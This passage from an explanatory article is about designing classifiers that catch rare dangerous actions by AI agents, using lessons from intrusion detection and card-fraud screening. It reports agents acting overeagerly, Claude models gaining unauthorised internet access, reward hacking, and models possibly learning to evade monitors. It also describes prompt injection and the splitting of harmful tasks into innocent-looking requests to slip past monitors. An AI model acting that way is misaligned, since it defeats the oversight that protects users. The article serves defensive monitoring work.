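# Lessons from fraud detection and medical screening for classifiers of rare dangerous AI actions

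## Rare events, false alarms and AI danger classifiers

A danger classifier is a model that scores how likely an AI agent's behaviour is to be seriously harmful. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands or send messages. A run, also called a trajectory or transcript, is the full record of an agent's work on one task.

Almost every AI run is harmless, so most of a danger classifier's alarms are false, and few real examples of dangerous actions exist to train or test it on. Banks that screen card payments for fraud, analysts who watch computer networks, radiologists who read mammograms and airport staff who search bags for weapons have dealt with both problems for decades and have left a record of what helped.

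An AI agent can cause harm without being hostile. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives four reasons why an agent might act dangerously. It may be overeager and go further towards the user's goal than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource it mistook for a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the agent may pursue a goal of its own. A classifier that judges the action itself can cover all four cases, because the remedy in each is to stop the action.

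### Blocking, review and training

Developers put danger classifiers to three uses, and the price of an error differs a great deal between them.

Blocking is the most direct option. The classifier scores an action before it runs, and the system blocks it if the score is too high. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in auto mode. That mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and a miss lets the harm happen.

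In review, also called offline monitoring, the classifier scores finished runs and a person reads the most suspicious ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies this arrangement, with a detector that scores each recorded session once and sends an analyst the sessions that trigger an alert. It counts identifying a hijacked session afterwards as a success, since by then nobody can prevent the hijacking. The volumes can be very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search through finished runs for evaluations in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One of the four incidents dated from January and was found only in August.

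A late flag can therefore still be useful for review, but it comes too late for blocking. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that nobody can recall stolen data once an agent has sent it. The paper marks a "harm window" in each harmful run, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful up to the tool call that completes the harmful goal, and credits a monitor only if its first flag falls inside that window. In one test, attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. The monitor with the best timing could flag 93% of the harmful runs, but its first flag fell inside the window in only about half. Most of the shortfall came from flags that were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm. Early flags matter little when an analyst reads the whole run afterwards, but a monitor that blocks on such steps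 can also stop a user's legitimate task halfway through, which is a false alarm.

The remaining use is in training, where a classifier's score can enter the reward as a penalty. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training shifts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. Yu et al. (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, apply such a penalty to reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of harmless attempts, and they subtract the reward for a correct answer from each flagged attempt. They also try a penalty proportional to the score, and a milder option that leaves flagged attempts out of the update. *RUBAS* (2026) describes a reward that covers the whole run, with separate marks for tool use, the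 arguments the agent passes to its tools, the final response and helpfulness. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model looks for new kinds of reward hacking during training and writes penalties for them, which a judge model then applies to each attempt.

A 5% false-alarm rate can be acceptable in training because no person reads the flags. But false alarms discourage harmless behaviour, and a model may learn to evade the classifier while keeping the dangerous behaviour.

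### Why real positives are few

Agents seldom do dangerous things, but researchers have measured the rates of some milder misconduct. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used automatic graders to label ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI model releases. One form of reward hacking, which they call calculator hacking, appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. Catastrophic actions are presumably much rarer.

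Examples of dangerous actions are scarce partly because the actions are rare, and partly because an action becomes a usable example only when somebody notices and records it. For auto mode, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but misses on only 52 real overeager actions. In each of the 52, Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session, and an employee refused it or flagged it later. With 52 examples, one more miss raises the measured miss rate by about two percentage points.

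As a system becomes safer, examples of its failures become scarcer. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a simulated humanoid that, once trained, failed about once in 110,000 attempts. Learning to predict its failures directly would have taken far more attempts than the 300,000 used to train the humanoid itself, so the predictor was trained on related agents that failed more often. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, found that as a simulated walking robot improves, falls disappear from the training data, and the model that predicts falls starts to lose its ability to recognize them. They keep old failures in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Training on this artificial mix produces scores that no longer match real frequencies, but fraud teams have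 a standard correction for this.

Developers can also generate synthetic positives, but a detector may then learn artifacts of the generation process. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of hijacked runs. A simple text classifier separated hijacked from harmless runs almost perfectly on this data, but all five detectors did no better than chance on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. One of the strongest signs of a harmless run in the synthetic data was the token "2026", which was left over from the templates used to generate it.

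### From error rates to precision

Four quantities describe a detector at work.

- **Prevalence** ($\pi$), or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are truly positive: fraudulent, cancerous, dangerous.
- **Sensitivity** ($s$), or recall, is the share of true positives that the detector flags. The rest is the miss rate.
- **The false-alarm rate** ($f$), or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.
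- **Precision**, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are true.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of the harmless cases, which is quite compatible with 99.9% of its flags being false. The two have different denominators, and Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that a flagged case is positive equals the probability that a case is both positive and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged at all. A case is positive and flagged with probability $\pi s$. It is harmless and flagged with probability $(1-\pi) f$. Hence

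$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a week, of which ten are dangerous, and its classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. (These numbers are invented.) The classifier flags nine of the ten dangerous runs and 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000. Its precision is 9 in roughly 10,009, or 0.09%, so a reviewer would read about 1,100 flagged runs for each dangerous one.

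This classifier is useful. A flag multiplies the odds that a run is dangerous by $s/f$, which here is 90, and the week's flags include nine of the ten dangerous runs while covering only a hundredth of the traffic. But dangerous runs are so rare that the odds after a flag are still only about 1 to 1,111, up from 1 to 99,999.

The formula also shows that any large gain in precision would have to come from reducing false alarms. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.1%. For half of the flags to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, roughly a thousandth of its present value. False alarms also outnumber true ones in less extreme cases. Young's University of Texas lecture *Foundations of Computer Security* describes a network where 1% of connections are attacks and a detector that correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless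 connections. About 92% of its alarms are false. Stefan Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection, the best known of this type, has the same form.

All four quantities depend on what counts as one case. A blocking classifier scores actions, and a run may contain hundreds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if each check on a harmless run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. By the same formula, $1-(1-f)^n$, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate per action would interrupt 63% of harmless 100-action runs. Real checks on one run are seldom independent, so the true figure can be lower. Even so, a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per action or per run.

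### Two ways to set the threshold

A classifier produces scores, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. One method starts from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a miss, and let $p$ be the probability that a given run is dangerous. Flagging the run has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, because the flag is a mistake only if the run is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

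$$p \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this rule, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give a shorter version. The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. Elkan notes that it can therefore be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

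The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning scores that match actual frequencies. For example, about 2% of the runs that score 2% should be dangerous. The rule also requires $C_{miss}$ to be the harm that a flag would avert. Blocking an action averts the whole harm, but flagging a finished run for review can avert only harm that is still preventable, such as a repeat of the same incident. The same action can therefore justify a lower threshold for blocking than for review.

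The other method sets the threshold by review capacity. An alert budget is the number of flags that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. If the budget is $k$ flags a week, the team flags the week's $k$ highest scores, and the $k$-th highest score is the threshold. Researchers often express the budget as a cap on the false-alarm rate instead and maximise sensitivity under that cap. Gao does this, as do Pramod and colleagues. The two versions are nearly equivalent when almost all cases are harmless. Pramod and colleagues observe that review capacity, rather than a precision target, determines the operating point in practice.

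The methods can disagree by a wide margin. Suppose the classifier in the invented example has calibrated scores that fall into four bands.

| Runs in a week, by score | Probability of danger | Dangerous runs expected |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 3% | 3 |
| Next 900 | 0.33% | 3 |
| Next 9,000 | 0.033% | 3 |
| Remaining 990,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Suppose a review costs $50 and a missed dangerous run costs $10 million. The cost threshold is then 50 / 10,000,050, or about 0.0005%. The top three bands exceed it, so under the rule a team does 10,000 reviews a week, which cost $500,000 and catch nine dangerous runs. A team with time for 100 reviews reads only the top band and catches three. It saves $495,000 on reviewing but accepts $60 million of expected harm from the other six.

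The formula can also be solved for the cost of a miss that a review budget implies. A team that stops after the top 100 flags leaves unread runs with a 1 in 300 chance of danger. At 50 dollars a review, that is sensible only if a miss costs less than about 15,000 dollars. Anyone who considers the event catastrophic would put the cost higher, so the budget in this example is too small. The team can hire more reviewers or make each review cheaper, for instance by having a slower, more careful model re-read the flags first.

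Once a miss costs more than about 50 million dollars, even the lowest band exceeds the cost rule's threshold, and the rule requires reviewing all million runs. That conclusion depends on the lowest band having a probability of one in a million rather than, say, one in a hundred million, and checking this would take millions of correctly labelled runs. The budget rule needs only the order of the scores to be right, a weaker requirement that classifiers meet more often. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases well but gives probabilities that are much too extreme. Some developers build caution into the score itself, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a failure predictor for robots that deliberately overestimates the danger. Such scores can still order cases for review, but using them in the cost formula would count the same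 caution twice.

For catastrophic events, the budget is the more practical way to choose this week's flags, and the cost rule is more useful for testing whether the budget is even close to large enough.

Ties can also make ranking less useful. Many monitors built on language models give whole-number scores, often from 1 to 10. If a large share of harmless runs receive the top score, no threshold can separate them from the dangerous ones. In an extreme case, Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor that read whole conversations had a false-alarm rate of at least 63% on prompt-injection attacks at every threshold.

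### Measures that mislead at low prevalence

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is the worst measure to use for rare events. In the invented example, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate, while the one that finds nine of the ten dangerous runs looks worse at 99.0%. Ling and Sheng explain that standard learning methods, which aim for accuracy, tend to label everything negative when positives are rare, and that this is often the right result if accuracy is the goal. The mistake is to treat a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad.

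Precision can also mislead because it depends on the test set as well as the detector. On a balanced test set, half dangerous and half harmless, the same classifier has a precision of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or 98.9%. On the company's traffic, its precision is 0.09%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives measurements for one detector on three pools of data. Precision averaged 95.5% on two pools where positives made up 100% and 82% of the cases. On the third, where they made up 10.5%, precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by Bayes' rule. The detector had a false-alarm rate of 36% throughout, but this could not be measured on the all-positive pool because false alarms can only occur on negatives.

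Tests of agent monitors are open to the same criticism. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied this share, which also affects F1, a popular score that averages precision and sensitivity. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that even on research data, between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream monitors came from safe runs. With the same error rates, that percentage would rise as dangerous runs became rarer.

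Some evaluators prefer the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random harmless one. Prevalence does not enter into it, so it travels better between test sets. But it averages over every possible threshold, including thousands that no review team could afford. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, which sounds respectable. With 2% of sessions under attack it produced about twelve false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% its precision would be 0.4%. Gao reports a starker case, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 dangerous cases at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget. (Gao had required 40 cases for a firm conclusion, and treats the result as provisional.)

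It is better to measure sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, then combine them with the prevalence expected in use through Bayes' rule. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for using a language model to monitor agents' actions. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, 32% of its flags would be correct if one run in 50 were hijacked, but only about one flag in 4,300 would be correct if one run in 100,000 were hijacked, as in the invented example.

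Even this calculation needs care with its inputs. Prevalence is hard to know in advance. Williams and colleagues predicted the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 before looking at the live figures, and their prediction was 21 times too low. When positives are this rare, an error of that size changes precision by almost the same factor. The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless cases go into the test. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of those AgentDrift included as hard cases. That difference lowers its precision at 2% prevalence from 11.7% to 3.9%. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, where harmless runs are plentiful. By Gao's formula, setting a 5% false-alarm threshold with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. About 330,000, a third of one week's runs, are enough for the nine-in-a-million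 rate that the invented company needs. Measuring sensitivity, however, requires dangerous runs.

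## How false alarms limit intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system checks records of computer and network activity and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Some systems look for signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Others learn what is normal for each user or machine and flag departures from it, which is called anomaly detection. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit the usefulness of these systems more than missed attacks do. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

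### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write about a million audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day and used an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave in system logs to estimate that each would affect ten records. About 20 of the million daily records would therefore belong to an intrusion, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000.

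To count alarms, Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each. The table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to this prevalence at four false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision at 100% sensitivity | At 70% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
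| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Most alarms are real only once the false-alarm rate falls to about 1 in 100,000. Better sensitivity adds little precision here either. In the third row, doubling sensitivity from 50% to 100% raises precision from 50% to 67%, while a tenfold increase in false alarms cuts precision from 67% to 17%. These figures measure only precision, and a detector with 50% sensitivity still misses an intrusion every day.

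Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the requirement. But when testers tried attacks that were new to the detectors, sensitivity fell sharply while false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but barely changed the harmless background traffic. If so, the tests did not properly measure the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar harmless activity.

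### What counts as one case

Two of Axelsson's assumptions are guesses. One is the number of intrusions, and the other is that a security officer needs at least half of the alarms to be real. Nobody had tested the second assumption for intrusion detection, so Axelsson borrowed from research on control rooms in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

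The choice of unit matters more. The prevalence is the same whether a case is one record (20 in a million) or one event (2 in 100,000), but the workload differs. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that classifies events raises one false alarm a day, and one that classifies single records raises ten. With perfect sensitivity, the record-level detector also raises 20 true alarms, so its precision is still 67%, but those 20 alarms come from only two break-ins. An officer who opened one investigation for each break-in and one for each false alarm would find a break-in in two of the twelve investigations.

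A larger unit makes the target false-alarm rate look much easier to reach, but the detector still has to be just as accurate. Suppose a case is one user's activity over one day, and the site has 24 users and two break-ins a day, each using one account. Prevalence is then 2 in 24, and a false-alarm rate of 4% gives a precision of about 69%. However, each user-day contains roughly 4,200 events, and a detector that independently errs once in 100,000 events will raise a false alarm on about 4% of harmless user-days. Whatever the unit, most alarms are real only if there are fewer than two false ones a day.

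A larger unit can let the detector combine evidence that is too weak in any single event. Axelsson concedes that he "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and notes that an intruder using another person's account may leave many more traces than that. The 1-in-100,000 figure is therefore a requirement for detectors that judge small pieces of activity separately, and it does not show that good detection is impossible.

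Researchers went on to build many anomaly detectors with machine learning, but security teams rarely deployed them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson suggested several reasons. Errors have serious consequences in this field, attack data is scarce, and ordinary network traffic varies so much that unusual events happen all the time. Detectors also flag unusual activity without showing whether it is an attack, which is what the operator needs to know. Sommer and Paxson call this a semantic gap. In a 2026 paper from the security company CrowdStrike, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues still list the semantic gap and the extreme shortage of positive examples as reasons such detectors proved hard to put into operation.

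### Alarms in working security centres

Large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that reviews alarms and responds to attacks. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 staff at seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The sample was small and not random, because the researchers depended on managers for access.

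The percentage in the title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false "but we still have to look at them". This was the analyst's impression, but later papers have treated it as a measurement. *CORTEX* (2025), for example, cites the study for "false-positive rates approaching 99%". Even taken literally, the remark describes precision (1% of alarms were real) rather than the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm.

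Analysts use "false positive" to cover both false alarms, where no security event took place, and benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. One interviewee had a customer that apparently sold folding side tables called drop tables. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because it also caught real attacks. At another centre, analysts puzzled over a flood of unusual network traffic until they learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. A more accurate detector would not remove them, because the detector already identifies the activity correctly but lacks information about the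 organisation.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. They obtained 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and the investigators' reports on every known successful attack. They also sorted the alerts from the last 20 months of that period by cause.

| Cause of alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
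|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The share of true alerts depends on what counts as true. Axelsson counted attempted intrusions, and by that standard at least 27% of the alerts were true. If only successful attacks count, 0.01% were true. That share also depends heavily on counting alerts instead of incidents, because one attack on a database server produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. Without that attack, the share would have been less than one in a million. The 578 days of data included three successful attacks.

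From 2020 the centre dealt with 45% of alerts by automatically blocking their sources. That still left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each, far too many to read one by one. This volume slowed the response to the database attack. The attacker got in at 03:42 and the first alert came two minutes later, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack and cut the server off until 07:11.

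Yang and colleagues warn that misses deserve as much concern as false alarms. Four of the 11 successful attacks on one research centre from 2018 to 2022 raised no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from account owners or through other channels. The centre's network is unusually open, and the data leaves out alerts from software on individual machines. Still, the four misses are a reason not to take Axelsson to mean that sensitivity is a solved problem.

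### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses, reconstructs the attack. The attackers entered Target's network using login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of Target's payment terminals. They then installed software on an internal server to send the card data out, and updated it twice around 2 December.

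Target's malware detector, made by FireEye, reportedly raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed malware. An antivirus product had flagged the same server around 28 November. Data began to leave the network on 2 December, so at least two warnings came in time to prevent the theft. Target's security staff did not act on them and had not allowed FireEye's software to delete malware automatically. Company officials testified that they did not know of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

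It is less clear why nobody acted. One FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave staff little idea of what was at stake, and the Senate staff suggest that employees might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. This is conjecture, and the report does not state how many alerts Target received in those weeks or what share were real. Alahmadi and colleagues add that an operations centre in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where it went no further. They also say that switching off automatic deletion is common, because teams that see many false alarms do not trust a tool to act by itself. If both explanations apply to Target, false alarms made staff slower to believe an alert and had already led the company to turn off automatic deletion, the only response that did not depend on staff believing the warning.

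### Allow-lists, grouping and context

Preventing false alarms saves analysts the work of handling them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing more precise detection rules, repeats the criticism that most machine learning in security centres is an "end of pipe" solution, which classifies, ranks or groups a large volume of alerts after they have been raised. Analysts can instead narrow the rules or add an allow-list of known harmless sources.

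An allow-list can remove many benign triggers. In Yang and colleagues' data, hired security testers accounted for 2.7 million alerts and the centre's own scheduled scans for another 195,000. But somebody has to keep the list up to date. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented. Attackers can also imitate something on the list. The Target attackers disguised their software as a legitimate product from a company called BMC, so a list based on product names might have let it through.

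In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested how reducing false positives affects detection in a simulated company network modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulation includes about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. A set of detection rules found 69% of the attacks, with 4,310 false positives a day. Canale then let the system learn which rules fired on which users and machines during normal activity, and suppressed those combinations. False positives fell to 62 a day, and the rules still found 60% of the attacks. However, tuned pipelines lost about two thirds of their sensitivity on attack types not used in tuning.

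Grouping deals with the unit problem directly. Instead of judging each event, a system collects signals about the same person, machine or account. In Canale's version each of these has a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, and a new signal of weight $w$ raises it to

$$1-(1-r)(1-w).$$

Two signals of weight 0.5 bring the risk to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens. Signals from rules that fire often get less weight. A signal with score $q$ from a rule that fires $n$ times a day has weight $q/(1+n/10)$, so a signal with score 0.9 has weight 0.82 if its rule fires once a day and 0.09 if it fires 90 times. It would take 13 of the weaker signals in quick succession to raise an alert. Some of each signal's weight also passes to connected accounts and machines, because an attacker who steals a login on one machine often uses it on another.

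When limited to ten false positives a day, the untuned rules detected essentially none of the attacks, the tuned rules detected 52%, and grouping the tuned signals across connected accounts and machines detected 71%. Ten false positives among 415,000 events is about 1 in 40,000, which is not far from Axelsson's requirement. But Canale acknowledges that the simulation is a best case, in which every system is logged and every identity is known. On a real authentication log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the same methods detected the activity of a team of test attackers only once within the false-positive limit.

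Grouping alerts can also destroy evidence. The monitoring software at the supercomputing centre merges repeated scans from one source into a single alert and drops the list of machines that the attacker probed. Yang and colleagues could identify the targeted machine for only about half of the alerts. For many of the rest, they found it in connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years. A team that groups alerts should keep the original alerts.

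Context is the best remedy for benign triggers but the hardest to automate, because much of it is not written down. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. A developer who wants to build their knowledge into a classifier therefore cannot simply ask them for the rules.

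### Waiting for a second signal

When one alarm is weak evidence, a team can wait for another before responding. In Axelsson's setting, an alarm from a detector with 70% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 700, which raises the probability to only 1.4%. A second, independent alarm about the same activity multiplies the odds by 700 again and raises the probability to 91%.

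Treating alarms as independent is a strong assumption. The furniture shop's tenth alarm adds no information beyond the first, because the same harmless cause produces them all. Two signals from different kinds of detector are stronger evidence than two from the same rule. Requiring both signals also lowers sensitivity. If each detector independently catches 70% of attacks, only 49% of attacks trigger both.

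*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the optimal time to wait before acting on a detector's signals. Acting on every signal is expensive when few users are attackers, but ignoring signals makes the detector worthless. Because the optimal policy is hard to implement, the paper also proposes a simpler "myopic" policy, which does not plan the whole sequence of future decisions. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than rules common in practice, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals.

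Waiting for a second signal makes sense only if the harm builds up slowly or is reversible, and only if there is a firm commitment to act when that signal comes. Target had several signals over a few days and should not have waited longer.

### Language models as a first reader

In much recent work, a language model reviews alerts first. Khanna and colleagues trained one on alerts that human analysts at a large security centre had labelled. The test set alone contained 42,686 alerts from a single week. At the paper's estimate of roughly an hour per alert, reviewing them that week would occupy about a thousand full-time analysts. The model was right in 82.6% of cases. A second model estimated how likely each verdict was to be correct, so the centre could automatically close alerts when that likelihood was high.

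The analysts were comfortable with automatic closing if no more than 2% of the closed alerts were malicious. The researchers set the threshold to meet this target on two weeks of data, but a threshold can go out of date quickly. In the following week, 9.2% of the closed alerts were malicious.

Canale found a similar trade-off in simulation. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it read but also discarded between 31% and 44% of the attacks. If a queue held 1,000 false alarms and ten real attacks, about 100 false alarms and six attacks would remain, and precision would rise from 1% to about 6%. That is a large improvement by Axelsson's standard, but a team that fears a catastrophe might well prefer the longer queue with all ten attacks. Misleading text controlled by an attacker made the model discard more attacks.

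Canale's remedy was to limit in advance which alerts the model could close. A fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts to analysts regardless of the model's assessment, and the model could close others only when its confidence was very high. In three simulated networks, the complete system, using Google's Gemini 4 to read alerts, detected 61% of all attacks at 5.8 false positives a day, and the model discarded none of the 25 attacks it was allowed to decide on. In three new networks, the system detected 57% and the model discarded four attacks. The system detected only 17% of attacks whose types had been held out from tuning.

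Published benchmarks can understate the problem of false alarms. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, including all 50 false positives. But half of those alerts were real attacks, and a model with no errors on 50 harmless alerts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. On another set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 recognised four of the five attacks.

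Mistaken closures are also hard to discover. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this kind of triage, notes that a closed alert may get no further review. To estimate how many attacks its model discards, a centre would need people to investigate a random sample of closed alerts.

### Agents whose harmless work resembles an attack

A coding agent may read files that contain passwords, probe network connections, install software and delete directories because a user asked it to. We should therefore expect many benign triggers from its monitor, and making the monitor better at recognising such actions will not eliminate these triggers.

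Context may help more with monitoring agents than with monitoring networks, because the developer often has the information that network analysts lack. This includes a record of the user's request and the permissions that came with it, which a classifier can compare with each action. The classifier should give much less weight to explanations in files or web pages that the agent has read, since an attacker may have written them.

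Grouping signals also works well for agents, and a run is a natural group. Combining signals from several runs, by user account or by the system the agents are working on, helps when somebody splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Allow-lists work for routine actions, and Claude Code has one, but an entry should specify both the action and where it is harmless. For example, "delete files in this run's temporary folder" is a safer entry than "delete files".

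An agent can do a lot of damage in a minute, so letting it continue while waiting for a second signal is a poor idea. But a developer can usually pause an agent, whereas a security centre cannot pause an outside attacker. A slower model or a person can then provide the second signal during the pause, and a false alarm causes only a delay. When harm takes many steps, each reversible, a monitor can let the run continue and gather evidence.

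Failed attempts by AI agents should be treated differently from failed attempts in network security. Failed scans by strangers on the internet are routine, and the supercomputing centre sensibly blocks millions of them without human review. But when a developer's own agent tries something dangerous and fails, the same model may be running in thousands of other runs where the attempt could succeed, so those alerts should be near the top of the review queue.

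## How card fraud teams choose which payments to investigate

Card fraud teams get better feedback on their decisions than security centres, which often never learn whether an alert they closed was a real attack. A fraud investigator can phone the cardholder, and cardholders have good reason to report charges they don't recognise. Researchers can therefore use card fraud to test how a detector should learn from its reviewers' verdicts, and how best to choose cases for review when reviewers can check only a tiny share of them.

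### From payment request to verdict

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a five-layer system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. The first layer, the terminal, makes routine checks, such as whether the card is active and the account has enough money. These checks must finish within milliseconds. The second layer is a set of blocking rules that investigators write by hand. The real rules are confidential, but one might refuse any internet payment on an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the payment request, not the cardholder's history, which keeps them fast. They also have to be very precise, because each false alarm turns away a legitimate customer.

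If the thief's payment passes both layers, the bank authorises it. The remaining layers are mainly for stopping further payments on the same card. The system compares the payment with the card's history, including average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. Handwritten rules then score the payment. For example, it might score 0.95 if the previous payment was made on another continent less than an hour earlier. A classifier trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud, and it can detect patterns that no investigator has thought of.

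In the last layer, human investigators take the most suspicious payments, phone the cardholders and label each payment genuine or fraudulent. If they find fraud, they block the card and usually check its other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, some recent systems skip the investigator when the score is very high and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message. This is faster and produces more labels, but a bank that asks its customers too often may lose their trust.

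Most payments never lead to a call. The bank eventually labels these payments fraudulent if the cardholder disputes them, or genuine by default if nobody complains for long enough. The verification delay is the time between a decision and learning whether it was right, and for most payments it lasts from a week to about a month.

Fraud teams thus leave most blocking to a few precise rules and use the less precise learned score mainly for review.

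### Precision in the top k

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets, one from 2013 and one from 2014–15, which together contain 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The larger dataset averages 185,000 payments a day, roughly 440 of them fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

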